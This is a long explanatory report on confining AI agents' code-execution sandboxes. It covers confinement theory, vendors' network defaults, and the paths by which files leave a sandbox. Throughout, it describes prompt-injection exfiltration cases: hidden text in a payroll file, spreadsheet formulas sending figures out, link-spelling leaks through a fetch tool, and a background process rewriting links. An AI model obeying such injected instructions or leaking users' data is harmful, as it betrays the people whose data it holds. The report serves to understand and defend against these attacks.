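# Sandboxed Code Execution Without Network Access for AI Agents

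## What is a code-execution sandbox, and what would it mean to confine it?

A code-execution sandbox is a temporary, isolated computer on which an AI agent runs programs. An agent here is a language model that calls tools in a loop. It requests an action, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next step. One such tool is the code interpreter, which runs code the model has written and returns the output. OpenAI and Anthropic supply sandboxes along with their models, and specialist firms such as E2B rent them to developers who build their own agents.

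The isolation is meant to protect the host machine from faulty or malicious code written by a model, and to keep the data that goes in, often a company's own files, from reaching anyone else. Computer scientists have long called this second aim confinement, which means keeping a program from passing the data it receives to anyone but its caller. A sandbox with its network switched off is about the simplest confined tool an agent can have. If confinement fails there, it is unlikely to hold for an agent with a web browser and an email account.

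### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a payroll manager uploads a spreadsheet of names and salaries and asks an assistant for total pay by department. According to OpenAI's tool documentation, *Code Interpreter*, any file in the model's input goes automatically into a "container", which OpenAI describes as a fully sandboxed virtual machine. (Elsewhere, the word usually means a weaker form of isolation, a group of processes that shares its host's operating-system kernel.) The model then writes a short Python program to calculate the totals, and the sandbox runs it. If the program fails, the model can rewrite it and run it again until it works. Any chart or new spreadsheet the program makes stays in the container, and the model's next message cites it so that the user can download it. The container expires after 20 minutes without use, and OpenAI discards the data.

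Anthropic documents much the same cycle for its Claude models. Claude can run shell commands and create and edit files. Each command returns its output, its error messages and a number that indicates success or failure. Each command also gets a new, empty output directory, and when the command finishes, the system captures the files at the top level of that directory for download. Files elsewhere stay in the container. The container has no internet access, so programs can use only the libraries that Anthropic installed beforehand. Containers last longer than OpenAI's. The system saves an idle container after about five minutes, and a request can restore it within 30 days of the container's creation.

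In both designs, the program's text output goes to the model, and the manager sees whatever the model then writes. So for the purposes of confinement, the model is the program's caller.

### A hidden instruction in the payroll file

Now suppose that a contractor supplied one tab of the spreadsheet and typed an instruction into it, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant reading the file to send the salaries to a stranger. The manager can't see the instruction, but the model receives it as text along with the manager's request, and may act on it as if the manager had written it. Hiding instructions in content so that a model reading it will follow them is called prompt injection.

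Even a capable model is vulnerable to prompt injection because it has no internal division between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with an older attack on databases. Programmers were able to fix that attack at its root because a database engine can keep commands apart from data. A language model receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Developers can make prompt injection harder by training a model to favour real instructions or by marking which passages are data, but neither method creates a boundary between the two. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection.

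*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) shows the mechanism in a harmless experiment from November 2026. Howard gave two assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five visible questions and asked for worked answers. One version of the PDF also held a sixth problem, invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document and solved the sixth problem anyway.

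All of this can happen even when the user is honest. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes 100 test tasks in which an honest user makes a reasonable request about a document that someone else has tampered with. In some, a hidden footer reverses the document's decision, for example from reject to accept, and includes an instruction to the agent not to mention the change.

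The code deserves no more trust than the least trustworthy text the model has read, because the model writes its program after reading the contractor's line. The program might add up the departments correctly and also do something else with the salaries, and a payroll manager who asked for totals is unlikely to read the Python. David C advises designers to imagine the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools, and to rely on safeguards outside the model. An attacker with direct access to a code interpreter could run any program, so the sandbox has to confine every program, including those a well-behaved model would never write.

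### Lampson's problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described that requirement using a customer who gives data to a service, a program that somebody else wrote and owns. The service can harm the customer in two ways. It may do the work badly, which leaves evidence in the wrong results, or it may leak the data to its owner, which generally leaves no sign. In the payroll case, the manager is the customer, the model's Python program is the service, and the stranger takes the owner's role. The manager could receive a correct table of department totals and have no hint that the program had leaked the salaries.

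Lampson wanted to be able to confine any program so that it could not leak information, even if confinement stopped it from working. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be enough, but Lampson thought this "quite impractical", since even a request to the operating system to open a file is a call, and innocuous-looking requests can leak information. A workable rule lets the program call software that the customer trusts, above all the operating system, and confines everything else it calls. The operating system must then block every path through which information could leak. Lampson doubted that all such paths could be found rigorously in a system of even moderate complexity, but sorted the known ones into storage, legitimate and covert channels.

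Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can later read. Lampson's examples include a file in the owner's directory and a message sent to the owner's process. A subtler one uses file locks. Whether a file is open or closed conveys one bit, so two programs that can both test the lock can pass a stream of bits without writing anything in the file. In a tool call, the storage channels are disks, caches or containers that more than one session can access. Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, and a container that lasts 30 days violates that condition. If only the manager's own account can reopen the container, the stranger cannot retrieve the data directly. But a second poisoned file, opened in the same container a week later, could lead the model to salary data left over from the first.

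Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, because the owner must get a copy and a service could encode a few bits of the customer's data in the amount. Anthropic charges for some code execution by running time, so a program can still change the bill by running longer. But the stranger never sees that bill, and Lampson noted that a leak through the cost of resources disappears when the customer pays for them.

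The tool call's output is a much wider legitimate channel. The program prints text, the model reads it, and the model may have other tools. Returning the salaries to the model does not breach confinement, because the model is the caller. But the model has also read the contractor's instruction, so it may pass the salaries on by another route even if the interpreter is perfectly confined.

*Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials*, by the security firm PromptArmor, demonstrates a leak of this sort in a spreadsheet assistant. White-on-white text in an imported table of industry statistics led the assistant to collect figures from a confidential financial model in the same workbook. The assistant then inserted a formula that sent those figures to an outside server, without needing the user's approval. Ramp, which makes the assistant, fixed the flaw on March 16, 2026. PromptArmor found a nearly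 identical risk in Claude for Excel, whose approval step did not display the dangerous formula, and Anthropic added a warning that shows it in full. Isolating a Python program would not have fixed either product, because data could leave through a formula that the agent put in the user's document.

Covert channels are paths that nobody designed to carry information. For example, a program can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can measure the resulting slowdowns and decode them as ones and zeros. Even with noise, a suitable code can get the message through, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the first program has some effect on the second's speed. In a tool call, the physical machine could serve as a covert channel because it may run other customers' sandboxes at the same time. DNS lookups, which turn names such as example.com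 into network addresses, can also be used to carry other data.

### How hard are covert channels to close?

Lampson's answer in principle was masking. The customer specifies in advance everything an outsider could observe, and the operating system makes the program conform, if necessary by slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses. Two years later, *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, by Steven Lipner of the MITRE Corporation, examined what that would take. Lipner proposed to deal with storage by proving that the operating system stops borrowed programs from writing where a formal security policy forbids it. The covert channels relied on time, because the program and its author can both watch a clock. Lipner suggested showing each program a virtual time that depends only on its own activity.

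However, people also have clocks outside the computer. Purdue University's lecture notes *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels* report Lipner's conclusion that system designers can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel brings a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty" and may be impossible where programs share physical resources. An engineer who worked on Multics, an early time-sharing system, similarly recalls on the history site Multicians that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel".

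Later work partly qualifies this conclusion. *Time Protection* (2018) describes changes to seL4, a small operating-system kernel, that divide a machine almost completely between its users. The changes removed timing channels with little performance overhead, but only as far as existing hardware allowed. Sharing hardware also makes cloud computing cheap, so a sandbox provider has an ongoing reason not to divide its machines completely.

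Lampson offered a less demanding fallback, which is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. How well this protects data depends on the data's size. A covert channel that carries one bit a second for 20 minutes would leak 1,200 bits. A salary of up to about a million dollars, exact to the dollar, takes 20 bits, so the channel could leak 60 salaries. That is enough to expose a small firm's payroll but far too little to expose a hospital's scans.

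*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that limiting how much an AI agent can leak does not necessarily limit the harm. An ordinary program does not pick out the most damaging part of a record, so a small leak probably does little harm. An agent that can reason about what would hurt most may use the whole leak to send that one fact, such as whether a named person has a particular diagnosis, which takes a single bit. On this argument, limiting leakage limits harm only if the sender does not choose strategically, the sender and receiver have no common ground for settling which fact to send, or the remaining capacity is too small even for the most damaging fact. The argument is theoretical, and the paper reports no experiment. Still, prompt injection seems to make common ground easy to establish, since whoever writes the hidden instruction can name the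 fact.

### What the caller hands over

Lampson's approach starts with a program that has many possible paths and tries to block them, while another tradition starts with a program that has none. Most software today runs with all the rights of the person who starts it. Miller and Shapiro point out in *Paradigm Regained* that a game of Solitaire needs only a window and perhaps one file for saved games, yet it could read its player's email without breaking any rule of the system. Ambient authority means the rights a program holds because of where it runs, without anyone having granted them for the task.

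The alternative is the capability, a reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains why this makes confinement possible. In a capability system, a program can pass a reference only to something it can already reach, so passing references cannot connect two parties that no path linked before. If no chain of references leads from a program to an outside party, the program cannot send that party anything, whatever its code does. The KeyKOS operating system confined programs this way in the 1980s.

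Miller and Shapiro illustrate the idea with a pocket calculator. A buyer who distrusts the manufacturer may worry about wrong sums but can safely type in private figures, because no wires come out of the box. If the manufacturer offers the same calculator on its website, the buyer loses that assurance because they cannot see what the service is connected to. Hosted sandboxes have the same problem. The payroll manager cannot inspect the connections and has to rely on the provider's description or on outsiders who probe the sandbox. Miller and Shapiro say that the calculator argument covers only open communication, not covert channels.

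*LACUNA* (2026) applies the capability idea to code that agents write. It uses an optional check in the programming language Scala 3 to track which capabilities each piece of code holds. A function that holds none cannot read a file, open a network connection, print, or send data back to the model. The last restriction is unusual because it also limits the legitimate channel back to a model that may have read a hidden instruction.

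Calculation suits confinement because the caller can supply everything the program needs before it starts. To add up salaries, for example, a program needs only the spreadsheet, a Python interpreter and a few libraries. Cutting every other connection doesn't affect the task unless the program needs a library that nobody installed. A search tool, however, has to send its query out, and *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) demonstrated that an agent under prompt injection can leak company secrets through such a tool. An email tool delivers data to people other than the caller, so it would be useless if fully confined. A developer can restrict the recipients, but then has to judge which recipients are safe.

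### Three questions to ask of a sandbox

Designers of agent systems usually take several of these conditions for granted. *Kairos* (2026), a design for policing agents' effects on the outside world, states its assumptions explicitly: its monitor controls every channel, the model's provider does not collude with the attacker, and the host machine is trustworthy. For a sandbox that runs the payroll program, we can test such assumptions by using the record of leaks and escapes to answer three separate questions.

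If the code can reach the network, it can send the salaries straight to the stranger. Providers differ in their default network settings, and turning network access off may still allow some kinds of traffic.

Software enforces the sandbox's limits, and a flaw in that software could let a program escape onto the host machine. The host has its own network connection and may hold other customers' data, so a program could still leak private data, such as salaries, from a sandbox that has no network access.

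A program can misuse the authority it already holds without leaving its sandbox. It may find a password or an access key there, or reach a cloud machine's metadata service, an internal address that supplies the machine's settings and temporary credentials. With these it could read far more than the one spreadsheet the manager uploaded, and every request it made would look authorised to the receiving system.

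## Which services switch the network off by default?

The code execution tool in Anthropic's API has no internet access. OpenAI's hosted containers are also offline unless the customer enables access. E2B's sandboxes can reach the whole internet until the developer restricts them. The default matters because it applies whenever a developer hasn't thought about the network, and the people using the developer's software are unlikely to know what the developer chose.

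Defaults can differ between products from the same company. OpenAI turns network access off by default in Codex, its coding agent, but allows outbound traffic by default in the sandboxes it supplies through its Agents API, a separate service. The cloud version of Codex has no internet access while the agent is running, and the version on a user's own computer also keeps its network off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The table gives each default as the company documented it in the month shown.

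| Service | Documented | Outbound access by default | Other settings | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, API code execution tool | August 2026 | None | None | No customer |
| OpenAI, hosted containers | November 2026 | None | Listed domains only | An administrator and the developer, acting together |
| OpenAI, Agents API sandboxes | September 2026 | Everything | Off, or 1 to 100 listed hosts | The developer, directly or through a template |
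| OpenAI, Codex in the cloud | May 2026 | None while the agent runs | Full access, or listed domains | Users, once an administrator permits it |
| OpenAI, Codex on a user's computer | May 2026 | None | On, with or without rules for particular domains | The user |
| E2B, sandboxes | November 2026 | Everything | Off, or lists of allowed and denied destinations | The developer, even while the sandbox runs |

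### Services that start offline

Anthropic's arrangement is the simplest because it has no network setting. A developer adds the tool to a request with two fixed fields, its version and its name. A careless developer therefore can't put the container online by choosing the wrong option, and neither can a model following a hidden instruction.

However, an agent with an offline container may still be able to reach the web. Developers can give the same model Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools, and Claude then filters the results inside a code execution container before reading them. Text that anyone on the web could have written can therefore enter a container that has no web connection. Anthropic also drops its separate charge for code execution when a request includes the current versions of these tools, which gives developers a small financial reason to use them with code execution.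 In the payroll case, the Python program would still have no connection, but the model could put salaries into a search query.

OpenAI's hosted containers, which its code interpreter and shell tool share, have no network access by default. To allow it, an administrator must first list the domains that anyone in the organisation may use, and the developer must then set a network policy in each request that needs access. The policy can narrow the administrator's list but not add to it, and a request that names an unlisted domain fails. A request without a network policy gets an offline container, even if the administrator has approved some domains.

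Under this design, the code in the container controls neither decision. The contractor's hidden instruction may change what the Python program does, but the program runs after the developer's software has sent the request with its network policy. To change the policy, an attacker would also have to influence that software.

Once a developer allows a domain, the protection depends on which domain it is. OpenAI warns that allowing any domain creates a risk of data theft through prompt injection, and tells developers to allow only domains that they trust and that attackers cannot use to receive stolen data. The second condition is harder to meet, because a reputable site fails it if strangers can open accounts there and collect what others upload.

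### E2B's off switch

Many agents built on E2B need to install software or call other services, so an open default suits them. For the payroll application, the developer has to set `allow_internet_access` to false when creating the sandbox, which makes E2B block all outbound connections. Internally, this setting is the same as a rule that denies every address, and some details of how E2B's rules work could leave a developer with less isolation than expected.

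If an address appears in both the allow list and the deny list, E2B allows it. This makes it easy to write a policy such as "deny everything except this server", but adding an address to the deny list won't block it if somebody allowed it earlier and forgot.

If a developer blocks all traffic except to one domain, E2B also opens a path to 8.8.8.8, Google's public DNS server, so that the sandbox can look up the domain's network address. The sandbox can send any traffic to that server, not only lookups, even if the developer adds the server to the deny list. The developer can close the path by supplying an empty list of DNS servers and writing the names the program needs into a file inside the sandbox. E2B can still deliver the traffic because it reads the requested name from each web request and makes the connection itself. The extra path opens only when the allow list contains a domain, so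 it stays closed when the network is fully off.

E2B also lets a developer change the network rules while the sandbox is running. The developer could start with the network on, install the libraries the program needs, switch the network off, and only then upload the salaries. A malicious library would then be running in the same sandbox as the salaries but would have no outbound connection to send them through.

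The same feature can remove the protection by accident, because an update replaces the existing outbound rules instead of adding to them. If a developer sends an empty update, it deletes every rule that was set when the sandbox was created, including the one that denied all outbound traffic, and the sandbox returns to its open default. Changing a single rule therefore requires sending all the others again.

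The off switch covers outgoing connections, but E2B sandboxes also have public web addresses through which outsiders can reach a service running inside. A developer could use one to show a customer a website that an agent has just built. A separate option controls this public traffic, and developers can set it only when creating the sandbox. If the traffic stayed open, a program could in principle serve the salary file as a web page for a stranger to download. The stranger would first need the address, which is difficult to learn if the program can't make outgoing connections, but the model might reveal it through another tool. A payroll application doesn't need public access, so its developer has good reason to block traffic in both directions.

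### What works without a connection?

Calculating the payroll totals needs no network connection, and neither do most of Anthropic's examples for its offline tool, such as calculating a standard deviation, analysing a table and drawing a chart. Providers can support more offline tasks by installing more software in advance. Anthropic includes programs that unpack archives, search text and query small databases, while OpenAI's hosted containers come with Python, JavaScript, Java, PHP, Ruby and Go.

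When a sandbox lacks a library, a person can often supply it. Simon Willison, a software developer who has tested these sandboxes since 2023, gives an example in his dated notes, *32 posts tagged “code-interpreter”*. In July 2024 he wanted to use DuckDB, a database program, in ChatGPT's offline sandbox. ChatGPT identified the kind of machine it was running on, Willison found and uploaded the matching package file, and DuckDB ran. An agent working alone overnight would have no one to fetch the file, so it would have to find another method or stop.

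Some tasks need outside data even though the code does not need a connection. In January 2026 Willison asked ChatGPT how air quality in Los Angeles had changed over 20 years. The sandbox could not make outbound requests, but ChatGPT had a separate download tool, which saved a spreadsheet of official statistics into the sandbox for a Python program to read. The program therefore gets its data without a network connection, though someone still has to make the download tool safe.

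Other tasks are hard to split this way because each step depends on the reply to the last one. A program that tests a live web service has to send a request, read the response and use it to choose the next request. In OpenAI's example of a container limited to listed domains, the model has to install two libraries, fetch pages about software releases and write a digest. A developer could fetch those pages beforehand, but not if the agent has to follow links and decide which pages matter.

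These examples don't show what share of agents' work needs the network. A proper comparison would give an agent the same tasks with the network on and off, with the same libraries installed, and count how many it completed in each case. It would also need to separate tasks that fail for lack of a connection from tasks that fail only because a library is missing, since a provider can install the library in advance without opening the network.

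### From Code Interpreter to ChatGPT Work

ChatGPT users wanted network access enough to work around its absence. OpenAI introduced Code Interpreter in 2023 and blocked its programs from making outbound requests. Users soon looked for ways to bring in what the sandbox lacked. Some uploaded package files by hand, and in July 2024 Nico Ritschel automated the process with a custom version of ChatGPT. An outside service fetched the package from PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, split it into pieces if it was too large, and returned it as files. ChatGPT then saved the files to a disk that Code Interpreter could read, which Willison had not thought possible. The sandbox stayed offline throughout, because the files arrived through a feature that OpenAI had built for delivering them.

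In December 2024 Willison noticed that Python in ChatGPT's Canvas, a pane for editing documents and code, could make network requests, while Code Interpreter still could not. The requests came from the user's browser, outside the sandbox, and could reach any site that accepts such requests from other web pages. ChatGPT displayed a warning and asked the user to review the code first. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise control whether Canvas runs code and what network access it has by default, according to OpenAI's *Feature controls and integrations with your tools*.

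In 2025 OpenAI added optional internet access to Codex and warned that prompt injection could lead to the theft of code or secrets. The default list of allowed domains, meant for installing common software, had 71 entries. Willison pointed out that any of them might offer an unexpected way to send data out, and he thought OpenAI's advice to allow only certain types of web request was sensible. OpenAI gives stronger advice to customers in regulated fields, warning that open internet access exposes Codex to prompt injection, malware and data theft, and recommending that they limit it to internal sources or specific trusted sites. Those customers are not allowed to use Codex with protected health information.

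By January 2026 the main ChatGPT sandbox had changed too. Willison (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* that programs still couldn't make outbound requests directly, but they could install packages through a proxy that OpenAI ran. The download tool from the Los Angeles example was also new. Willison tested whether a hidden instruction could use that tool to send private data out in a web address. The tool refused an address that ChatGPT had assembled, because the address had not appeared earlier in the conversation. A separate browsing tool accepted a short invented address but blocked a longer one containing text from the conversation.

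Willison concluded that the design was probably safe but wondered whether it would survive a skilled attacker. The short address leaves some room for doubt, because a salary takes only 20 bits by the earlier calculation, or a few characters of text. If the filter looks mainly for long passages, it might miss a single salary.

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks. In *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, published on August 30, Willison (2026) found that the code environment in its cloud version could reach the internet. Users can limit it to a list of allowed domains, but Willison's experiments, not an OpenAI specification, are the basis for his finding that the default "appears" to be open to all. He called internet access by far the most exciting feature of the product, because Work can copy a software project from GitHub, install its dependencies, and use it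 to interact with other sites.

Meanwhile, ordinary ChatGPT had become more closed. A proxy blocked its programs from contacting websites, and the package installation that Willison had found in January no longer seemed to work. OpenAI now offers a closed environment and an open one in the same app, and paying subscribers switch between them by choosing a tab labelled "Chat" or "Work". The payroll manager's choice of tab determines whether the contractor's instruction can send the salaries directly from Python. The labels don't indicate this, and OpenAI's published advice on choosing between them, which Willison quotes and finds almost useless, is about the kind of result the user wants.

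Anthropic's services are similarly divided. Its API tool is offline, but the equivalent container in the Claude apps has had restricted internet access since its introduction in September 2025. It can install packages from PyPI and npm (the main collection of JavaScript software) and copy projects from GitHub, but Willison found that it could do little else. Customers who run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the cloud can choose among levels of network access, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*. A security team that approves "Claude's sandbox" without naming the product has therefore not established whether the code can reach the network.

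### What else changes when the network is open

The most obvious difference between Chat and Work is network access, but they also differ in which files a program can read and send out. Chat gives each conversation a fresh set of files that no other conversation can reach, while Work gives each session its own folder and keeps it after the session ends. When Willison looked, there were 171 folders, and all running sessions appeared to share the same storage, so one session could see another's edits immediately.

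In Lampson's terms, this is a storage channel between sessions. As with a reused container, a poisoned file opened later could lead the model to salaries left over from an earlier task. Here the open network would also let the program send them straight to the stranger. A fresh set of files for each conversation would protect the salaries even with the network open, because the later program would have no access to them.

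Work can also reach the network by means other than its Python programs. It includes a full Chrome browser that can fill in forms, and it can build and publish websites, which are private to the user by default. An administrator who limits the domains that code may contact would therefore also want to know whether the same limits apply to the browser.

ChatGPT Work can read private data, reads material from strangers, and can communicate with the outside. The AI Wire's *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026), a summary of Willison's post, reports that the safety of this combination was the biggest question he left open. According to the summary, OpenAI had not explained how Work defends against prompt injection. Willison expected it to use the same automatic review as Codex but had not seen that confirmed. Such review may stop many attacks, but it relies on recognising a bad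 action, while an offline sandbox blocks the connection even when the attack goes unrecognised.

On a desktop computer, each new ChatGPT Work task can run either in the cloud or on the user's own machine, according to Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*. In local mode, the agent works directly with the user's files and applications, and the cloud sandbox's network settings don't apply.

### Checking that the switch works

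A provider's documentation shows what a setting is intended to do, which is weaker evidence than a test of the sandbox. One agent platform accepted and validated network settings for its Python sandbox, but told users that it was still rolling out enforcement. Until the rollout was complete, programs kept the default, public internet access. A developer who missed the notice could have switched the network off, received no error message, and run a payroll program with internet access.

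A setting's name can also suggest more isolation than the setting provides. Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, offers public, sandbox and VPC modes. The VPC mode connects the code to a customer's private network in Amazon's cloud. The sandbox mode may not cut every connection, although a developer could reasonably assume so from its name. Amazon has changed its description of that mode since introducing it.

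Developers can test the switch by running a program inside the sandbox that tries to connect to something, but the result can be misleading. On E2B, a blocked connection can look successful because the firewall has to accept a connection before it can decide whether to allow the destination. The connection appears open although nothing reaches the other end. E2B therefore advises developers to check for a reply from the destination, such as a web server's status code. Mistaking a closed network for an open one is harmless in itself, but a developer who has learned to ignore apparent connections may later ignore a real one.

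A failed connection shows only that one route was closed on the day of the test. ChatGPT's sandbox gained package installation and apparently lost it within eight months, so a test result from January would have been wrong by August. Willison found no official documentation of the new capabilities when they arrived.

Such a test also leaves some routes unchecked. *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*, an account of exploring the sandbox in 2024, reports that name lookups and direct connections to numeric addresses both failed. Yet the sandbox was running a web server, which puzzled the writer because a machine with no network seemed to have no use for one. Even a sandbox that can't reach the internet has to receive code and return results. E2B notes that developers can still run commands and move files when a sandbox has no DNS server.

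## How do files and results cross the boundary when there is no network?

OpenAI's servers connected to the web server inside ChatGPT's sandbox to deliver the user's uploads and the model's Python code, and to collect the printed results and finished files. Park worked out this arrangement in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, from tests for the security firm Trend Micro in 2024.

Code inside an offline sandbox can't redirect the sandbox's connection to the provider, so it can't use that connection to contact a third party. But the code controls what goes into the files and text that the provider collects, and the person or program that receives them may pass them on or act on their contents.

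### Anthropic's paths

With Anthropic's API, the developer's application uploads the payroll spreadsheet to the Files API, Anthropic's storage service for files used with Claude, and receives an identifier. The application includes that identifier in its request, and the spreadsheet appears in the container.

Anthropic's system captures files from the output directory and automatically sends the application an identifier for each one with the command's result. Claude doesn't see these identifiers, so Anthropic advises developers who depend on receiving a file to have Claude print the directory's contents in the same command. For the same reason, a program could save an extra file without Claude learning about it. Only the developer's application could download that file, but if the application gives its user every captured file, the user would receive the extra one too.

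The application also receives whatever the program prints for Claude, because the API's response contains each command and its result.

The 30-day limit covers everything in the container, but captured files stay in the Files API until someone deletes them, so a developer who wants the salaries gone has to delete those copies separately. An application reopens a container by sending its identifier with a new request. With a newer version of the tool that lets code call other tools, Python variables can survive along with the files, so a salary table loaded into memory might still be there after someone deletes the spreadsheet. Developers could easily underestimate how long the container's data lasts, because the expiry time in each response is a shorter, rolling value, not the 30-day limit.

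### OpenAI's paths

OpenAI automatically copies input files into the container, and the developer's application can add others through an interface for container files. Programs start in the directory `/mnt/data`, which is also the supported place for files that a user will download. When the model's message cites a finished file, the citation includes the file's name and the identifiers the application needs to fetch it. OpenAI's system leaves the file in the container until the application requests it, unlike Anthropic's.

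Every operation on a container, even looking up its details or deleting a file, restarts the 20-minute limit on inactivity, so an application can keep the data available by continuing to use the container. It can also delete the container as soon as the work is done. After a container expires, OpenAI retains only a snapshot of its description, and nobody can restore the contents. OpenAI recommends that developers treat containers as temporary and store whatever they need on their own systems, where they can decide how long to keep the finished payroll report.

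A developer may also reuse a container without meaning to. In OpenAI's automatic mode, a request can go to a container still active from earlier in the conversation, so a second poisoned file could end up in the same container as the salaries. Anthropic creates a new container for each request unless the application specifies an existing one.

In the table, "application" means the developer's software.

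| Path | Who starts the transfer | Who can read the result | How long the data stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, uploaded file | The application | Code in the container | Up to 30 days in the container |
| Anthropic, output file | Anthropic's system, when a command ends | The application | Until someone deletes it |
| Anthropic, printed text | The program | Claude and the application | Up to 30 days with the container's data, and as long as anyone keeps the conversation |
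| OpenAI, uploaded file | OpenAI's system or the application | Code in the container | Until the container expires or the application deletes it |
| OpenAI, output file | The application | The application | Until the container expires or the application deletes it, apart from downloaded copies |
| OpenAI, printed text | The program | The model and the application | As long as anyone keeps the conversation |

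Once a program has printed the salaries, deleting the container does not remove them from the conversation.

### Who could receive a salary?

A program could pass a salary along any of these paths by printing it, saving it in an output file, putting it in the file's name, or leaving it in the container for a later session. None of the paths leads directly to the stranger, who would need credentials for the developer's account to download anything. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes an attack that avoided the need for the victim's credentials by uploading files to the attacker's own account through an allowed domain, but that attack requires a network connection.

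The manager could still leak the salaries by accident. Suppose the program adds a hidden sheet of individual salaries to the workbook of department totals, and the manager sends the workbook to the contractor who supplied one of the original tabs. The sandbox would have worked as designed, but the salaries would leak because the manager trusted a file that untrusted code had written.

Park showed how an attacker could tamper with a user's documents in a similar way. A hidden instruction could make ChatGPT start a background program that watched for documents the user uploaded and replaced their links with links to malicious websites. The program stopped when the session ended, but a session could last several hours, and one injection could affect every document in it. The user would download the altered documents and might share them with colleagues. In the payroll case, such a program could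 put a salary into a link's address, and anyone who clicked the link would send the salary to the website's owner.

Park recommended disabling or limiting background processes and checking data as it enters and leaves the sandbox. OpenAI still lets developers run services inside its API containers, which some legitimate tasks need. A payroll developer could use a new container for each document so a program started by one document could not alter the next.

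The provider's own software also has to read untrusted files. In June 2024 Park uploaded a spreadsheet whose hyperlink caused an error in ChatGPT's sandbox. The web server didn't handle the error properly and showed the user only a generic message. OpenAI fixed the flaw by December. Park argued that attackers could use such flaws to crash services or leak data, though the reported test produced only the error.

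The model's other tools, such as search and email, remain a way out for anything the program prints, whatever the sandbox's network setting.

### ChatGPT's download tool

In January 2026, ChatGPT fetched the Los Angeles air-quality data with a tool called `container.download`, giving it a web address and a place in the sandbox to save the file. *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* (Willison, 2026) describes the tool as a privileged fetching mechanism for selected public addresses. To see where the tool's requests came from, Willison had ChatGPT download a file from a server whose logs he could read. The request came from an address in Microsoft's cloud and was labelled as coming from ChatGPT. Code in the sandbox could not make such a request, so a component outside must have fetched the file and saved it inside.

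Even a download sends some information out, because the website receives the requested address and often records it. An attacker could tell a model to download from an address on the attacker's site with a salary added to the end. The attacker could then read the salary in the site's records. The download tool prevented the simplest version of this attack by refusing addresses that had not already appeared in the conversation, because an address with a salary attached would be new.

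According to the error message, ChatGPT had to open the address with its browsing tool before downloading from it. The download tool's protection therefore depended partly on the browsing tool, which had accepted the short address Willison made up.

Two days after Willison published these tests, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) set out a related rule for web browsing. OpenAI keeps an index of public web addresses, built by a crawler that has no access to anyone's conversations. The agent can automatically open an address in the index, because it probably doesn't contain a particular user's secrets. If an address isn't in the index, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI thought a list of trusted websites would be weaker, partly because a trusted site can redirect a visitor to an untrusted one.

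According to OpenAI, the wider system, Safe Url, checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks whether to send it, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to try something else.

These rules cover what data the request sends out. They don't make the downloaded file trustworthy, because a public spreadsheet can contain a hidden instruction just as the contractor's tab did.

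A model can also reveal information by choosing among permitted addresses. Anthropic's web fetch tool let Claude open addresses entered by the user, returned by a search, or found on a page it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had exploited the permission to follow links on fetched pages, using a website whose links let a visitor spell out words one letter at a time. Claude followed the links and revealed the user's name, home city and employer. It could reveal a six-digit salary the same way, with six choices among ten links. Anthropic said it had already found the flaw internally, and fixed it by preventing the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

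It is unclear whether ChatGPT's download tool still exists. In a July 2026 post on OpenAI's community forum, *ChatGPT 5.6 uses the offline Python/shell sandbox to do HTTP requests*, a user reported that Python in ordinary ChatGPT still couldn't reach the internet. The model repeatedly tried to fetch Apple's documentation from the sandbox, failed, and fell back on web search. The post does not mention the download tool. Willison's August comparison of Chat and Work lists internet access for code as a feature that Chat lacks, but that doesn't show whether the download tool is gone, because the tool never gave the sandbox's code its own connection.

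According to the forum post, ChatGPT's activity log listed the documentation as accessed even though the request had failed. Because a model's summary may be wrong, a developer who wants to know what entered or left a sandbox should check records of the actual transfers.

### Calling outside tools from offline code

Anthropic's programmatic tool calling lets code in its offline container call tools that the developer supplies. Ordinarily, Claude requests a tool, reads the result, and decides what to request next. To check whether 20 employees have stayed within their budgets, it might need 20 rounds and read thousands of expense records. With programmatic calling, Claude can write one script that performs all 20 lookups and prints only the names of employees who overspent.

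Programmatic tool calling can greatly reduce the amount of text Claude has to process. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* reports that the method cut billed input by about 38 percent on a project-management test with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. But it raised costs by about 8 percent on another set of tests, in which each turn needed only one or two sequential calls.

The container stays offline throughout. When the script reaches a tool call, it pauses, and Anthropic's API sends the request to the developer's application. The application runs the tool with its own network connection and passwords, then returns the result so the script can continue. If the application takes longer than about four minutes, the script gets an error.

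Code in the sandbox can then reach whatever those tools can reach. If the payroll developer supplies a tool that looks up department names in a company database, a malicious script could put salaries in the queries, but the salaries would go only to that database and perhaps its logs. If the tool can instead email any address, the script could send every salary to the stranger without opening a network connection itself.

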